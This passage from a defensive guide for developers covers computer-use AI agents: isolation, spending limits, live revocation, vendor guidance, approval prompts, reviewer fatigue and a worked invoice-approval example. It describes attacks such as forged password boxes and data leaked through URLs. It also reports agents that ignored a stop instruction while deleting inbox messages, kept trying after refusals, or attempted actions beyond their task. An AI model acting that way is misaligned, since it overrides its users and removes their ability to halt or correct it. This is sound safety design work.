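| Control | What it prevents if the agent is fooled | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate machine and account | Access to the user's own files and logins | Anything the agent's account may do |
| No stored secrets | Typing a password into a forged box | Misuse of a session that is already open |
| A short list of network destinations | Sending data to an attacker's server | Posting or emailing data through an allowed site |
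| A spending limit on the bank's server | Losses above the limit | Smaller payments to the wrong payee |
| Live revocation | Further actions once someone notices | Everything the agent did before then |

In a remote desktop, these controls have to cover the guest as well as the local machine. The local machine may need to reach only the guest's address, but the guest's browser can open any site the guest's network allows. Isolating the local machine also doesn't protect the company's files on the guest.

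In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a service for building business agents, a list of allowed sites prevents an agent from acting on other sites but not from opening them. Opening a site may be enough to leak private data, because the address can contain that data. A firewall that blocks the connection prevents this kind of leak.

The bank or card issuer has to enforce the spending limit, because a limit in the agent's instructions works only if the agent recognises that it is making a payment. A limit of 500 dollars per payment would still allow ten payments of 400, so the account also needs a daily limit and a list of approved payees. OpenAI advises developers to limit the steps, time or cost of each run, but an agent within those limits can still make a large payment with a single click.

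An operator has to be able to revoke an agent's access even when the agent ignores instructions. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A stop button should therefore cut the agent's connection instead of sending it another instruction. Amazon's cloud desktops let an operator revoke an agent's access from the live view. Disconnecting from a guest may leave its programs running, so the operator may also need to sign the account out.

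### Guidance from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all advise developers to isolate computer-use agents, but they differ on confirmations and logins.

| Company | Confirmations | Logins | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ask a person about decisions with meaningful real-world consequences | Avoid giving the model login details | A dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges |
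| OpenAI | Ask immediately before payments, deletions, installations, messages and changes to access | The user can approve a login in the original request, but must take over for the last step of a password change | An isolated browser or container |
| Google | Prepare everything, then ask before the final click | Ask before logging in to any account | A virtual machine, container or restricted browser profile |
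| Microsoft | A reviewer answers requests by email or in Copilot Studio | The developer can store a password for a particular site or program | A dedicated machine and a least-privilege account |

OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it, and tells developers to ask first. In an opaque region, this rule is safer than Google's, because a canvas page can send each keystroke to its server as the agent types, before anyone clicks "Submit". Google's approach saves time, because the agent fills in the whole form and the person checks it once.

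OpenAI also lets an agent accept browser permission prompts if the user's original request allowed it. The harness should apply that approval only to prompts the browser itself reports, not to ones drawn on a page.

Anthropic explains in its current documentation how to put a username and password in the model's prompt when a task requires a login, but it warns that using apps that require one increases the risk from prompt injection. An agent that knows the password can type it into a forged login box. Microsoft's stored passwords are tied to a site or program, but they may not work in Java programs, games, Citrix or other virtualised environments. These include many of the interfaces that expose no reliable structure. In these environments, the person should sign in before the agent starts.

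A model can return several actions at once, so a person who approves the first may not know about the others. Anthropic tells developers to check each action in a batch before it runs. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra operate computers by writing code, and one script can click many times, so developers have to enforce permissions in the functions that the script calls. In an opaque region, those functions receive only coordinates, so if the account can do lasting damage, the harness should allow one click per script and take a new screenshot after each.

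The companies also differ on payments. OpenAI's rules and Google's sample instructions allow them with confirmation, though Google advises against computer use where serious errors can't be corrected. Microsoft says its tool isn't intended for financial transactions. Microsoft reports success rates of about 80% on web tasks and 35% in desktop apps. It also warns developers not to rely on the agent's requests for human input as a fail-safe, because those requests may not appear when they're needed.

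Microsoft's setup guide nevertheless includes a sample task that ends "Submit the invoice form, no confirmation needed." A developer who copied this instruction into a real accounting system could start a payment without anyone checking, even though submitting an invoice isn't the same as paying it. The guide dates from the tool's preview, and some details may have changed since Lazrek (2026) announced the full release in May in *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available*.

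### What to show a person

A request for approval should say what the agent will do, what it expects to happen, and which facts come from outside the picture. For the payment dialog in the remote accounting program, it might look like this:

```
Exact action:     one left click at (625, 385) in the remote desktop
Model's reading:  the button "Pay", for 120.00 to "Harbour Supplies"
Region owner:     RDP client, reported by the local operating system
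Dialog's author:  unknown
Order on file:    120.00 to Harbour Supplies, from the purchasing system
Can be undone:    no
```

The harness should add a cropped screenshot that shows the whole dialog and some of its surroundings, with the click location marked. It should fill in every line except the model's reading, and keep text from the screen in quotation marks so nobody mistakes it for a system report. The request should also appear outside the remote desktop, for example on the user's phone, where nothing on the guest can cover or alter it.

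Existing requests often contain much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do. Coding agents typically showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, and users can learn even less from a pair of coordinates.

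*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether an action is recoverable. It also describes an agent that kept trying other approaches after someone had refused several of its requests. If a user refuses a payment, the harness should block that payment for the rest of the task, since the agent might otherwise press Enter instead of clicking "Pay". In an opaque region, the harness can reliably block the payment only through the account's permissions or the bank.

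### How well people catch mistakes

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands. They made about 409,000 decisions, and the average player missed one threat in three. The most frequently missed command ran a malicious script, and scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* reports that two thirds of players approved it even though the script was visible above the request. Players had only a minute and nothing to lose, so people at work may do better.

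Attention also seems to decline over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review code written by AI agents approve more of it over time and examine it less closely. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. Some of the increase could reflect justified trust, but the reviewers' comments were more consistent with habit.

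Asking less often may not be enough. Yan gave 113 people without professional software backgrounds a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of them beyond its task. One group reviewed each action, another left the decisions to a model, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". The standing rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the group that reviewed each action. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why these people approved so much.

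A picture that fools an agent may also fool a person. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, compared agents, people, and people supervising agents on 16 kinds of deceptive design, such as pre-selected options that share the user's data. Supervision helped, but some designs still worked, partly because supervisors focused too narrowly while watching the agent.

Looking harder doesn't help if the evidence is inadequate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same whether or not they found the defects. Someone who studies a perfect forgery of a payment dialog is in a similar position. The request should therefore give them something to compare with the picture, such as the order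 on file, or ask about something they know independently, such as whether the goods arrived.

### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose asking costs 2 dollars of someone's time and a wrong approval costs 5,000. Asking pays when the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

```
chance of error × share caught × loss > cost of asking

person catches every error:  2 / (1.0 × 5,000) = 0.04%
person catches half:         2 / (0.5 × 5,000) = 0.08%
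```

Asking is worthwhile when the agent's chance of error is above 0.04%, assuming the person catches every error, or above 0.08% if they catch half. In an opaque region, the chance of error is probably well above both thresholds. The best grounding model described earlier missed about one click in 14 on professional software, although most misses wouldn't cause a wrong payment.

The person's reliability matters more for the loss that remains. If the chance of error is 1%, acting without asking costs an average of 50 dollars per payment. Asking someone who catches every error reduces the average to 2 dollars. Asking someone who catches half of them reduces it to 27 dollars, of which 25 comes from the errors they miss. Asking is still worthwhile, but the remaining loss is a good reason to have a spending limit too.

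The share caught should be calculated only from cases where the agent is already wrong. People who catch most of an agent's clumsy mistakes might catch only 10% of the forgeries good enough to fool it, and the threshold for those forgeries would then be 0.4%.

| Cost of a wrong action | Threshold if the person catches every error | Threshold if the person catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 dollars | 0.04% | 0.08% |
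| 500 dollars, the bank's limit | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 5 dollars, to undo an edit | 40% | 80% |

The last row is why the scheme lets an agent make reversible edits without asking. Even if the agent got one edit in five wrong, correcting the mistakes would be less trouble than asking about every edit. These figures leave out the harm of refusing a genuine request. Including it would raise all the thresholds slightly.

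### Approving an invoice in a remote accounting program

Suppose a user asks an agent to approve this week's invoice from Harbour Supplies. The accounting program has no API and runs on a customer's Windows guest, which the agent reaches through an ordinary RDP picture with no relay. Clicking "Approve" sends the payment to the bank.

Before the agent starts, the user signs in to the guest with an account that can approve invoices but can't change suppliers' details. The agent doesn't have the password. The bank refuses any payment from this account above 500 dollars or to a payee outside an approved list.

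The agent opens the invoice and reads an amount of 120.00. It enlarges that part of the screenshot to check the decimal point. It then adds a missing cost code, saves the draft and reopens it to confirm the change. These steps need no approval because the user can undo them.

A box now appears with a message that the session has expired and a field for the password. The agent can't tell what drew the box, so it stops and tells the user. The user shouldn't type the password there either. Instead, they disconnect, reconnect through their usual shortcut and sign in that way. This keeps the password out of a fake box drawn by a webpage, but wouldn't protect it if malware controlled the guest.

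The agent then looks for evidence outside the guest. On the local machine, the company's purchasing system lists an order for 120.00 from Harbour Supplies, and the supplier's bank account matches the one on the invoice. If the accounts differed, the agent would stop, and the user could call the supplier on a phone number already on file.

Because the records match, the harness sends a request like the one above to the user's phone. The user remembers the delivery and allows one click on "Approve" for this invoice.

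The user takes three minutes to answer, and another invoice may have arrived in that time. The harness takes a fresh crop of the whole row, including the supplier's name and the amount, and compares it with the one the user saw. If anything relevant has changed, the approval no longer applies and the agent has to ask again. OpenAI's sample code also rechecks a target after approval, but it gets the target's position from the page's structure, which the agent doesn't have here.

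After the click, the agent checks the bank's records from the local machine, and it doesn't click again if the payment isn't there yet.

If the agent clicked the wrong row despite these checks and approved an invoice for 1,200.00, the bank would refuse the payment. But the bank would accept a wrong payment of 300.00 to another approved supplier, and the user would have to ask for the money back.
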